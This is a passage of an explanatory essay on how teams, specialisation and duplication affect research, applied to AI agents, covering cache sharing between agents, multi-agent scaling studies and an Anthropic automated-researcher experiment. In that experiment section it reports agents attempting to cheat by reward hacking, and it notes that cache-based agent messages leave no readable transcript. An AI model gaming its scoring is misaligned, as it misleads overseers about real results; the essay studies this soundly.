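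In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) traced the original result to the length of reference lists. Larger teams cite more references, and a longer list makes a later paper more likely to cite one of them, which lowers the disruption index regardless of the paper's content. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were equally long, the trend reversed. They also built an index that is calculated one reference at a time. It was better at identifying Nobel-winning papers and other recognised breakthroughs, and it rose with team size in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s.

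This is the strongest analysis so far for scientific papers, though it does not cover patents or software. It removes most of the reason to think that large teams are less original. But it does not show that communication takes little effort, because all these studies compare whole papers rather than output per person. A ten-person team whose paper is slightly more disruptive than a solo author's may still have used far more labour.

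### Copying working memory and passing it on

AI agents can do the first thing that the World Team could not. When a language model reads a text, it calculates a set of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word) at each layer, and stores them so that it doesn't have to process the text again. This store, called the key-value cache, serves as the model's working memory. An operator can copy the cache and start a hundred agents from the same point, each with everything the first had read and worked out.

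Merging what the hundred agents then discover is harder. Most systems still merge findings through text, but since 2025 researchers have tried passing caches directly between agents. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system in which agents with different roles, such as planner and critic, take turns working on a question. Each agent reasons without writing words and passes its cache to the next, and only the last one writes an answer.

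On nine sets of test questions, LatentMAS was up to 14.6% more accurate than the alternatives, produced 71% to 84% less text than agents that wrote to each other, and ran about four times as fast. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than a large company's best models. Zou and colleagues calculated that one internal reasoning step in a model of eight billion parameters could, in theory, hold as much as 377 tokens of text, but the measured gains were far smaller than that.

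Different models store their working memory, or cache, in different forms, so one model's cache must be converted before another can use it. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, trained a small neural network to convert one model's cache and blend it into another's. Accuracy was 3.1% to 5.4% higher than when the models exchanged text, and answers came 2.5 times as fast on average, mostly because the first model didn't have to write out text.

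Models generally need to be more similar to exchange richer messages. Liu (2026), in *Beyond tokens*, notes that two models can exchange embeddings (the numbers that represent individual words) even if they share only a vocabulary table, but embeddings contain none of the sender's reasoning. A full cache contains much more. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) describes transferring caches directly without any training, but only between models whose caches have exactly the same dimensions, such as two sizes of Qwen3.

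Higher accuracy alone does not prove that the receiving agent used the sender's thoughts. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) tested this by giving the receiver a cache from a different question. In one experiment, the sender saw four made-up facts and the receiver answered a multiple-choice question about them. With the right cache, a Qwen3 model using the LatentMAS method answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache that lacked the relevant facts, it got 23% to 25% right, about what it would get by guessing among four options.

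The results were very different on ordinary mathematics, science and medical questions, which the receiver could solve alone. Using another question's cache changed the Qwen3 models' scores by less than the 2.8 percentage points that Zou and colleagues had reported as the average gain over text. On the medical questions, blanking the cache lowered the score by 14.7 points, but substituting another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver apparently benefited from having a well-formed cache, regardless of its contents.

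Cheng and colleagues also ran the made-up facts through two other systems. They detected no transfer of the facts through Cache-to-Cache. KVComm, which passes on only 11 of the model's 36 layers, had roughly a tenth of the effect they saw with LatentMAS.

Direct transfer therefore works in at least one system, and it helps when the sender has information the receiver lacks, as is usual in research. In the test with made-up facts, the receiver also answered correctly when it got the facts as text, so the test does not show that a cache carries more than words can. None of these experiments involved months of accumulated research, where the gap between what an agent has learned and what it can write down might be largest.

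### When a team of agents beats a single agent

Most agents still communicate in text, and for them teamwork can do more harm than good. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 180 configurations of nine models, five arrangements and four sets of tasks. Teams and single agents had the same total amount of computing. A later version adds two sets of programming and command-line tasks, bringing the total to 260 configurations.

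The effect of teamwork depended mostly on whether the task could be divided. On financial analysis, a single agent scored 35% and a team with a coordinator scored 63%, which is 81% higher. One agent could study company filings while another read the news and a third assessed the effect on operations. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent.

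A single agent could make an object in the game by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting it. A team split this into researching the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The agents used up their budget on messages about unnecessary work.

The other tasks fell between these extremes. The best teams beat a single agent by 9% on web research and 6% on office tasks, while every team did slightly worse than a single agent at fixing software. Across all six sets of tasks, the average effect of using a team was −0.3%.

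The table compares the arrangements. A turn is one round of reasoning and response, and the error factor estimates how far failures spread through the work, based on the agents' logs.

| Arrangement | Who communicates | Turns per task | Error factor | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | nobody | 7.2 | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | nobody; a program joins the answers | 11.4 | 17.2 | 37.0% |
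| Decentralised | all agents debate with each other | 26.1 | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Centralised | agents report to a coordinator | 27.7 | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | a coordinator, plus some direct contact | 44.3 | 5.1 | 45.2% |

When agents worked independently, nobody checked their answers, so their mistakes ended up in the result. In other teams, a coordinator caught some of the mistakes, or the agents did by debating each other. The hybrid teams had both a coordinator and debate, but 12.4% of their errors were coordination failures, such as misread messages, compared with 1.8% in centralised teams.

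The figure of 17.2 measures the extra work caused by failures, and doesn't mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. They failed 63% of their tasks, only about 1.2 times the 53% rate for single agents. After Kim and colleagues accounted for the other differences between arrangements, the error factor on its own had no clear effect on performance.

Their best-supported finding is that teams stop helping once a single agent can do more than about 45% of the tasks. They also found that the number of turns grew roughly as the team size to the power of 1.7. Doubling a large team would multiply the turns by about 3.3, close to the fourfold increase in possible pairs. From this growth they inferred a hard limit of three or four agents, beyond which each has too little of the budget left to reason well.

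That limit follows from having a fixed budget of thinking to divide among agents, whereas an AI company adds agents mainly because it has more computing power. Kim and colleagues tested at most nine agents, and OpenAI has since used about 10,000 to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. That many agents could form nearly 50 million pairs, so they can't have solved it by all talking to each other. Kim and colleagues note that agents able to share their internal states directly might scale differently.

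In a smaller test, AI did worse when each agent saw only part of the information. In *SPD-RAG*, Akay, Kartal and colleagues (2026) asked questions that each required information from about 11 long documents. A single model that read all the documents scored 68.0 out of 100. A team with one agent per document, plus a model that combined their findings, scored 58.1 at 38% of the cost. Part of the gap may be because the team used a cheaper model to read the individual documents. The team still did much better than the 32.8 scored by a single agent that searched the whole collection for relevant passages.

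### Which costs an AI would still have

Much of what scientists lose in communication comes from limits specific to humans, who speak slowly and can't copy a skill or a state of mind. The seven managers in the example lose detail because each has to understand a finding and then restate it. Copies of a single AI model can avoid all these losses when they share a cache. Estimates of the duplication parameter λ from human research include the losses, so they may be too pessimistic for AI systems doing work that divides easily.

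Dividing work among agents causes other problems in any system. An agent that combines the work of a hundred copies must either process a hundred caches or rely on summaries, which lose detail just as a manager's would. If two agents read different documents, neither can notice that the documents contradict each other until the agents share what they read. When each step depends on the last, extra agents have to wait however well they communicate. Unlike people, though, an AI can put more of the problem in front of a single large model instead of dividing it.

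Direct transfer also requires sending much more data than text does. *Think Before You Speak* gives dimensions for a Qwen3 model with eight billion parameters that imply a cache of about 147 kilobytes per token, if each number occupies two bytes. The cache for a text of 100,000 tokens would take up almost 15 gigabytes, while the text itself would fit in less than one megabyte. Sending a cache saves the receiver from processing the text again, but sending one to thousands of agents would require a very fast network.

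A better connection between agents doesn't make their messages true. When Cheng and colleagues gave the receiver a cache with the wrong set of facts, about 64% of its answers matched those facts. A scientist who has to rebuild a colleague's argument may find the mistake in it. Agents that skip this step could pass on errors as efficiently as discoveries.

A company that wants to check what its agents tell each other may require them to write in plain text, even if that makes them slower, because a cache leaves no transcript that a human can read.

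## Training and specialisation

Scientists have to communicate so much partly because each knows only a small part of what a project requires. The economist Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, argued that scientists depend on one another more as knowledge accumulates. Isaac Newton wrote that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants, and Jones added that one must first climb up their backs, which gets harder as the body of knowledge grows.

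Jones called this the burden of knowledge. People can respond by training for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or by learning a narrower part of the field and relying on teammates for the rest. Jones's example is the microprocessor, which Ted Hoff conceived and developed with Stan Mazor. Neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip. According to the history Jones quotes, an engineer named Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did.

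Suppose a field takes ten years to learn in full and its researchers train for five. Each knows half of it, so two people can cover everything. If the field then doubles in size and training lengthens to six years, each researcher knows only 30% of it, and a team needs four people to cover it all. Training, specialisation and team size have all increased.

### The evidence from patents and careers

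Jones looked for these trends in 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. He also found birth dates for about 56,000 inventors by matching their names and zip codes to public records.

- The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, an increase of 35%.
- Inventors' average age at their first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade.
- The chance that a solo inventor would switch to a different technical field between one patent and the next fell by about 6% per decade.

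Teams of inventors grew in all 36 categories of technology that Jones examined. Teams were also larger where patents built on longer chains of earlier patents, and solo inventors in those areas switched fields less often. Drug patents had 2.91 inventors on average, and patents for amusement devices had 1.41. Yet inventors in almost every category obtained their first patent at about 29. Jones argued that fewer people would enter a field if it demanded much longer training for the same income. As a result, he argued, people train for about as long in every field and specialise more narrowly where there is more to learn.

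Teams could have grown for other reasons, such as more expensive equipment. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2016), in *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry*, studied mathematics after the Iron Curtain fell and a large body of Soviet work reached the West. Teams grew most in the subfields where the Soviets had been strongest. Mathematicians need little equipment, so it can hardly explain this pattern. Schweitzer and Brendel (2021), in *A burden of knowledge creation in academic research*, found all three of Jones's trends among economists over 45 years.

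Recent data fit less well. The median time from starting graduate school to a US doctorate in science or engineering rose from 6.4 years in 1974 to 7.7 in 1994, but fell to 6.8 by 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate*. Mathematicians now finish slightly sooner than they did in 1974. These figures leave out postdoctoral posts, which Jones noted had become more common in the life sciences.

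*Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) examined about 48,000 articles from six fields. Between 2010 and 2022, teams grew by 37% and papers covered a narrower range of topics, but the range of established researchers' work hardly changed. That range should have narrowed if the burden of knowledge were still rising. Perhaps it didn't because newcomers can skip much of what their predecessors learned. UCLA Anderson Review describes research by Esposito, who argues that ideas lose value over time, so economic models may overstate how much there is to learn. Jones himself acknowledged that a scientific revolution could simplify a field.

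Jones's trends are also small compared with the fall in research productivity. By a rough calculation that is not in his paper, if inventors work from age 29 to 65, starting 0.66 years later each decade shortens their careers by about 2% per decade. If each inventor still takes part in as many patents as before, the growth of teams lowers the number of patents per inventor by another 12% per decade. The 41-fold fall that Bloom and colleagues found across the US economy is a fall of more than a third per decade. The burden of knowledge might explain more of it if narrower inventors also have worse ideas, but Jones did not measure that effect.

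In Jones's model, the burden slows economic growth in the same way as a shortage of easy discoveries, so an estimate of the difficulty parameter β from human research includes both effects. An AI without the burden would face a lower β, but if the rough calculation is right, most of the difficulty would remain.

### Copying a trained researcher

Jones argued that the burden of knowledge arises because people start life knowing little, learn at a limited rate, and cannot hand over expertise the way they would hand over a machine. He thought better teaching could help, but that the speed of learning "probably faces physiological limits".

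The total time spent training people rises with their number. If 10,000 scientists each take 6.8 years to earn a doctorate, they spend 68,000 years in total, and the next generation has to start again. An AI company trains a model once and copies the resulting file. Each copy needs computing power to run, but it starts with everything the original learned in training.

In Jones's model, people specialise because each of them has to learn everything they know individually. Copying an AI removes that reason. If a developer trains a model on another field and runs 10,000 copies, the added training cost per copy is a ten-thousandth of the total, so the developer has little reason to leave the field out. The amount there is to know still depends on the subject, and learning more of it may take a larger training run, but the training doesn't have to be repeated for each copy.

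Some evidence suggests that broad knowledge is more useful in one person than spread across a team. Risha, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The Death of Renaissance Scientist*, studied 2.3 million scientists and classed a scientist as a generalist if no single field accounted for half of their papers. The share of generalists fell from about 55% in the 1960s to 40% in the 2010s. The study also compared all-generalist teams with all-specialist teams. As the number of fields a team covered rose from three to ten, the chance of producing a highly disruptive paper fell from 5.5% to 4.3% for specialist teams but held steady for generalist teams.

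This result relies on the same kind of disruption index that Huang and Xie found to be distorted by the length of reference lists. Generalists may also differ from specialists in talent or temperament. Nee and colleagues looked at citations instead and found that papers did better if the researcher had more experience in the paper's subfield, while breadth had no clear effect.

The value of breadth may also depend on how fast a field moves. Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili (2017), in *The Pace of Change and Creative Performance*, compared specialist and generalist mathematicians after the Soviet collapse. According to the summary in *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026), they argue that specialists do better in fast-changing fields and generalists in slow ones. People have to choose between depth and breadth because learning takes them so long, but an AI might have both.

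### Undiscovered public knowledge

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, described a kind of discovery that might be possible just by reading widely. Suppose one group of papers shows that A affects B, and another shows that B affects C. If nobody has read both, nobody knows that A might affect C, even though all the evidence is in print. Swanson called this "undiscovered public knowledge".

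His first example was Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes contract. *EpiphaNet*, a paper on software for finding such links, explains that a few medical reports described patients with unusually thick blood and unusually stiff red blood cells. Articles that did not mention Raynaud's in their titles reported that fish oil made blood thinner and red cells more flexible. Swanson was the first to suggest that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients.

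Researchers at Albany Medical College tested the idea in a trial of 32 patients, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They randomly assigned patients to take fish oil or olive oil capsules, without telling them which. In a letter to a journal, Swanson quoted their conclusion that fish oil may improve tolerance to cold and delay the contraction of blood vessels. The trial was small, but it supported a hypothesis that came entirely from reading.

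The method did not lead to many discoveries. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* notes that a decade passed before other researchers published a test of it, and that later studies mostly tried to reproduce Swanson's first findings. Candidate links are easy to find, but most are worthless. In *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, a program ranked indirect links to Raynaud's, and fish oil came 1,025th. Testing the candidates in that order, with 32 patients each, would have required nearly 33,000 patients to reach fish oil. Swanson had not searched this way, and he used judgement that the program lacked.

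Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, describe the general problem mathematically. A stock of A ideas has 2^A − 1 possible combinations, if each single idea counts as one. Twenty ideas have more than a million combinations and thirty more than a billion, so no researcher, however well read, can examine them all. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl expect that human judgement will still be needed to choose among the combinations for the next ten years or so, but this is an assumption of their model, not a finding.

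### Why broad models made so few connections

Large language models have read far more than Swanson could, and critics asked why they had discovered so little. One interviewer put this question to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, saying that the models had memorised almost all of human knowledge but had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery.

Interconnects' *Deep Research, information vs. insight, and the nature of science*, a 2025 essay, quotes this exchange and concludes that the AI tools of the time were good at processing information but would never be driven by insight. It also repeats a remark from social media that to a language model "a novel discovery is indistinguishable from an error". On this view, because a model learns to predict what people have written, it can't tell whether a claim is missing from the literature because it is false or because nobody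 has thought of it.

Ross Taylor, an AI researcher whom the essay quotes, proposed training a model only on documents written up to 1905, then testing whether it could arrive at special relativity or explain the photoelectric effect, as Einstein did that year. He had not run the experiment because he lacked the computing power.

Results since late 2025 have answered much of the objection. Noahpinion's 2026 essay *Superintelligence is already here, today* describes AI's progress on about 1,179 conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Within a few months, AI tools had helped get about 100 of them marked as solved. Most of this help was sophisticated literature search, which is close to what Swanson had in mind, since the useful results were already in print. In many cases, models combined existing theorems into new or better solutions, and in at least two, a model produced an original proof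 with little human input.

The essay also gives a more direct example of a link between fields. Google reports that its Gemini model used theorems from geometry and measure theory (the mathematics of length, area and volume) to make progress on questions about algorithms. People still chose the problems and checked every proof. OpenAI's Astra model has since solved ten open problems, so models can now make discoveries.

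These successes do not prove that breadth was the main cause, because models had also become better at reasoning and people had begun to use them for systematic searches. A model that has read two papers may never connect them unless somebody gives it a reason to. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Noahpinion, suggested trying 20 techniques on each of 1,000 problems. Testing all 20,000 combinations would be tedious for people but is feasible for AI.

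Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, where a proof can show whether a connection works. In medicine, a model with Swanson's breadth would still have to choose which of a thousand plausible treatments to test in a trial.

### Why AI researchers might still specialise

Even a model that knows every field has limited working memory. Recent or very detailed findings may not be in its training data, so an agent has to read them as it works. At 147 kilobytes per token, the figure implied for the Qwen3 model in the previous section, a thousand papers of 10,000 tokens each would take up about 1.5 terabytes. Dividing the papers among agents reduces the memory each one needs but can lower quality, as it did in the test by Akay and colleagues.

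That test measured the trade-off for one set of questions. The same pressure might produce lasting specialists, but this is conjecture, and an agent can replace one set of papers with another far faster than a person can retrain.

Experience gained after training is harder to share. A copy that spends months on one line of research gains knowledge that the other copies lack. If it keeps that knowledge in notes or working memory, the others must read the notes or receive the memory. The developer could instead train the model further on the new experience and copy the result, but this takes computing power and could weaken other skills. If further training stayed expensive, a company might prefer to keep experienced agents in their own specialties, though this is also conjecture.

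Scientists whose learning slows after their early training can come to rely too much on the ideas of that period. Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news site, describes a study of how scientists change with age, which found that the paper a scientist cites most often typically came out two years before the scientist's own first paper. A model that its developer never updated might also rely too much on the ideas of its training period, but the developer could replace it with a newer one.

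Some knowledge is not in the training data because nobody has written it down. If only Faggin knew how to make Hoff's design work, Hoff could not have learned it from a library. Laboratory scientists learn from practice how an instrument behaves or when a sample looks wrong. AI systems in different laboratories might have to learn such skills separately and so become specialists. This is plausible, but no one has measured how much research depends on unwritten skills. Unlike Faggin, an AI that had learned such a skill could pass it on by being copied.

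Developers also create a kind of specialisation when they give agents separate roles, such as planner and critic. Its effects are the best measured of the four. Kim and colleagues found that it can help a great deal or do harm, depending on whether the task divides easily. Agents with different roles can still be copies of the same model, with the same broad knowledge, and a developer can reassign them by changing their instructions.

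## Many researchers at once: duplication and variety of ideas

Copies of one AI model have the same knowledge and habits of thought, so a thousand copies working on one problem might all try the same thing first. Human researchers also waste effort by repeating each other's work and crowding into the same promising lines of research, which is one reason estimates of the duplication parameter λ are usually below 1.

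A made-up example shows how the loss arises. Suppose a problem has two possible approaches. Approach A has a 60% chance of being sound and approach B a 30% chance, independently of each other. If an approach is sound, each researcher who tries it has a 50% chance of solving the problem. Five researchers who all choose A have a 0.6 × (1 − 0.5^5), or 58.1%, chance of solving it. Another five on A raise the chance only to 59.9%, because they mostly find what the first five would have found, and all ten fail if A is unsound. If the second five try B instead, the chance rises to 70.3%.

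### Simultaneous discovery

Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace each developed a theory of evolution by natural selection. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time, according to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, described the conclusion usually drawn from such cases, that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers turn to the problem. He added that people had also been rediscovering this idea for centuries. In an earlier paper, which *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes, he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples".

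Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure duplication, which lists of famous cases can't do, and estimates that it affects about 2% to 3% of papers. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a discovery at least once, but only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If the average project was half finished, the risk was about 2.5% per project. Biologists deposit protein structures in a database before publication, and its records show that separate teams were working on the same structure for 2.9% of proteins. Clancy calculated that if the risk is 2% to 3% a year and a discoverer drops an idea, more likely than not no one else will discover it in the next twenty years.

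Important problems attract far more competitors. In the protein database, the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* examines about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 and finds that 105 involved several separate efforts and 72 involved several successes or near-successes. Lemley writes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that surveys find this pattern for almost all significant new technologies. These counts depend on judgements about which inventions were the same and whether the inventors knew of each other's work. Still, they fit Clancy's conclusion that researchers duplicate each other's work mostly where they can see in advance that a result will matter. An AI company would probably assign its agents to such problems too.

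Duplication can be useful. Merton pointed out that when several people solve a problem, we usually don't know how many others tried and failed, so a funder who had backed only one researcher might have got no solution. A second discovery also helps confirm the first and makes the field less likely to overlook the result. He thought there must be an optimum amount of duplication, beyond which more attempts barely improve the chance of success, but he could not say how to calculate it. In the made-up example, the second researcher on approach A raises the chance of a solution by 15 percentage points, and the tenth raises it by 0.06 points.

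### Estimating the duplication parameter

Economists estimate λ by comparing countries, industries or periods with different amounts of research. If two countries start with the same stock of knowledge, and one has four times the researchers but produces only twice as many new ideas, λ is 0.5, because 4^0.5 is 2. Real countries also differ in their stock of knowledge, so economists have to use statistics to separate the effect of extra researchers from the effect of earlier discoveries, which is difficult when both grow together.

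Nobody can count ideas directly. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) explains that some studies measure research effort in dollars and others in full-time researchers, while they measure results in patents or economy-wide productivity. Promising fields also attract more people, which can make extra researchers look more useful than they are.

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects past estimates of the exponent on research inputs, which corresponds to λ, ranging from 0.10 to 0.85. A single study by Porter and Stern produced values from 0.20 to 0.85, depending on the statistical model. The table shows how much faster progress would become at different values of λ if everything else stayed the same.

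| λ | Twice the researchers | A thousand times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.07 times | 2 times |
| 0.50 | 1.41 times | 32 times |
| 0.85 | 1.80 times | 355 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 1,000 times |

The choice of λ makes a modest difference for a human workforce that doubles over a few decades. But a company could multiply its AI systems a thousandfold, and then λ determines whether the speed-up is mild or enormous. Sequeira and Neves (2020) combined earlier estimates statistically in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, and noted that the results differ so much that the size of the effect is hard to assess. *Estimating Idea Production* describes the diminishing returns that Sequeira and Neves found as "fairly strong".

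Identical discoveries can explain only a small part of a low λ. If λ were 0.5, doubling the number of researchers would cut each one's output by 29%, far more than a duplication rate of 2% or 3% could cause. Some of the rest could come from partly overlapping work, from projects that researchers abandon once a rival publishes, or from new recruits being less able than existing researchers. This last cause would not affect an AI, since every copy of a model is equally capable, but copies probably think more alike than human researchers do.

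### How competition for credit spreads researchers out

If every scientist chose the approach that looked most promising on the evidence, they would all work on the same one. The philosopher Philip Kitcher, in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), argued that ambition helps to prevent this. A scientist who wants credit has a reason to work on a less popular approach, because fewer people will share the reward if it works.

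Suppose ten researchers face the two approaches from the example, and each successful approach earns a prize that its researchers share equally. With all ten on A, each can expect about 6% of a prize, while someone who moved to B alone could expect 15%. Researchers therefore move to B until seven are on A and three on B, when nobody can gain by switching. The chance of a solution is then 70.2%, compared with 59.9% if everyone had stayed on A. The best division, six on A and four on B, gives 70.6%, so selfish researchers come very close to the best result without anybody directing them.

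Science usually gives credit only to whoever makes a discovery first. Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), argued that this rule suits society because making the same discovery again adds little. The rule also draws researchers to the stronger approach, since those on the weaker one get nothing if the stronger one succeeds first. If a coin toss decides who was first whenever both approaches succeed, the ten researchers in the example settle with eight on A and two on the other approach. The chance of a solution is then 68.8%, so the rule puts slightly too many researchers on A in this case but still does much better than having everyone follow the evidence.

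Both arguments assume that researchers know roughly how likely each approach is to work and can switch freely between them. People who have trained for years in one method often can't switch. Copies of an AI model could, but they don't compete for prizes unless someone gives them a reason to. If they all judge A to be better and choose it, even a million of them can't raise the chance of a solution above 60%, while dividing them between the approaches could raise it to 72%.

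### When less communication helps

Researchers who start on different approaches may not stick with them for long. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Kevin Zollman simulated scientists choosing between two methods, one of which was slightly better. In each round, every scientist tested whichever method seemed better, then shared the results with their contacts.

When every scientist saw all the results, a run of bad luck could persuade the whole group to drop the better method, and then nobody collected the evidence that would have corrected the mistake. When each scientist heard from only a few others, some kept testing the unpopular method for longer. These groups agreed more slowly but were right more often. Strong initial opinions also protected the group from early mistakes, but combined with little communication, they kept it divided for too long.

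Zollman's historical example was research into the cause of stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than a thousand stomach biopsies found no bacteria, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria caused ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations with a wider range of settings and found that limiting communication helped only when the problem was hard, for instance because the two methods were almost equally good or each scientist had little data. On easier problems, fully connected groups reached the truth just as reliably and sooner.

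Groups of researchers who are separated do explore different things. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, when citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85% relative to their earlier share. The titles of papers from the two sides grew less alike each year until the war ended. The Cold War separated mathematicians for much longer. In 1990 Persi Diaconis of Harvard described asking a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for twenty years, and learning that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. The separation had preserved a different line of research but had also kept it from him.

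### Anthropic's nine automated researchers

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an experiment that compared copies of one model with and without different starting points. The task was weak-to-strong supervision, or training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher, which stands in for humans supervising AI smarter than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues scored each method by how much of the performance gap between teacher and student it recovered. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had trained on the correct answers.

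Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days. Each had its own workspace, but they posted findings on a shared forum and exchanged code. They reached 0.97 after 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

The comparison favours the agents somewhat. Their 800 hours equal 100 eight-hour working days, against at most 14 for the two people. The two people were also tuning known methods rather than looking for new ones. The agents could submit unlimited answers for scoring, and some tried to cheat (reward hacking), though Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. Even so, two people would need to work several times longer and invent something much better to match that score.

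Each of the nine agents had started with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools (methods for examining a model's internal workings) or giving some of the training data more weight. Wen and colleagues also ran nine agents without assigned directions, and sorted both teams' ideas into eleven families. The undirected agents quickly converged on a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. They made much less progress than the directed agents but still scored a little under 0.7, almost three times the human score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

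The starting directions most likely caused the difference, since both teams used the same model and the same number of agents. But each condition had only one team, so luck may have contributed. The experiment shows that the output of a fixed number of copies can depend heavily on how the work is divided, though we can't tell from it how much 90 agents would have achieved.

The winning methods did not always work in new settings. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while another scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. Wen and colleagues also tried one method at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4, and measured an improvement of 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it was one that had scored 0.78 in the original experiment. They suspect they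 applied it badly. They also warn that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they started with.

### How alike language models' ideas are

Agents might converge because they are copies of one model, but different models also give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most of the 25 models repeatedly called it a river.

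Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that these numbers are less worrying than they look. Two answers to the same question are similar partly because they share a subject and a format. Even among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% had a similarity above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so there was still some real repetition, but nobody had asked people the same questions for comparison. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own test, 80.5% of the answers about time mentioned a river, though many also offered rarer metaphors.

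Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, compared AI research ideas with human papers. They used five models and five agent designs to generate 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, and measured how far apart the ideas in each area were. The average distance was 0.554 for the AI ideas, 7.5% lower than the 0.599 for human papers. Mixing models raised the AI average only to 0.570. The AI ideas also stayed closer to the papers the agents had started from than later human work did.

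The small size of most of the models probably doesn't explain the result. Four of the five had at most 35 billion parameters, but the strongest, GPT-5.4, had the narrowest range of ideas, about 11% below the human figure. Part of the gap may come from style, since one model writes up its ideas more uniformly than hundreds of human authors do. The AI ideas were more concentrated than human papers in all twelve fields except mathematics.

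Variety can also shrink as an agent works. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that repeatedly edit the code for training a small model and keep whatever improves the score. Over 500 rounds, the number of different kinds of change fell by 50% to 70%, although the edits looked as varied as ever. The agents were not simply settling on the changes that worked best, because by round 300 their gains on the score were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as their gains on separate tests.

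AI ideas can also duplicate human ones. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports the experiment with two unpublished papers that Clark described. Both human authors noticed that the agents' hypotheses resembled their own first approaches. In a pilot study for *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026), an AI suggested research directions to 24 researchers, and four of them were in groups that received repeated ideas. If agents mostly have the ideas that people have first, adding agents to a field will speed up familiar lines of work more than it opens new ones.

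### Assigning variety to AI researchers

According to the survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), adding agents may not fix this narrowness. The survey points instead to methods that deliberately search for varied hypotheses. One simple method is to change the prompt, which Schaeffer and colleagues found reliably made models' answers more varied. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes a shared research environment in which a prompt instructs an agent to consider whether it is just following the others, list up to three technical assumptions that everyone is relying on, and suggest ways it could depart from them.

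A system built by He and colleagues includes variety in the research loop. It favours kinds of change that the agent has recently neglected and rejects proposals too similar to earlier ones. It also undoes recent changes when the score rises much faster than performance on a separate test. Together these measures reduced the loss of variety by 69.1% and barely slowed progress on the main score. Jiang and colleagues would also like developers to train models to give more varied answers, so that users don't have to ask for them.

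A company that runs all the agents can prevent duplication in ways that no scientific community can. In the example with ten researchers, it could assign six to approach A and four to B. Agents have no careers to protect, so some can work on a long shot for as long as the company likes. Merton observed that rivalry over credit makes scientists secretive early in their work. The agents that Wen and colleagues ran, by contrast, recorded even their failures, so the others didn't have to repeat them. A coordinator could also keep groups of agents apart for a while, as Zollman's results suggest for hard problems, then let them compare findings.

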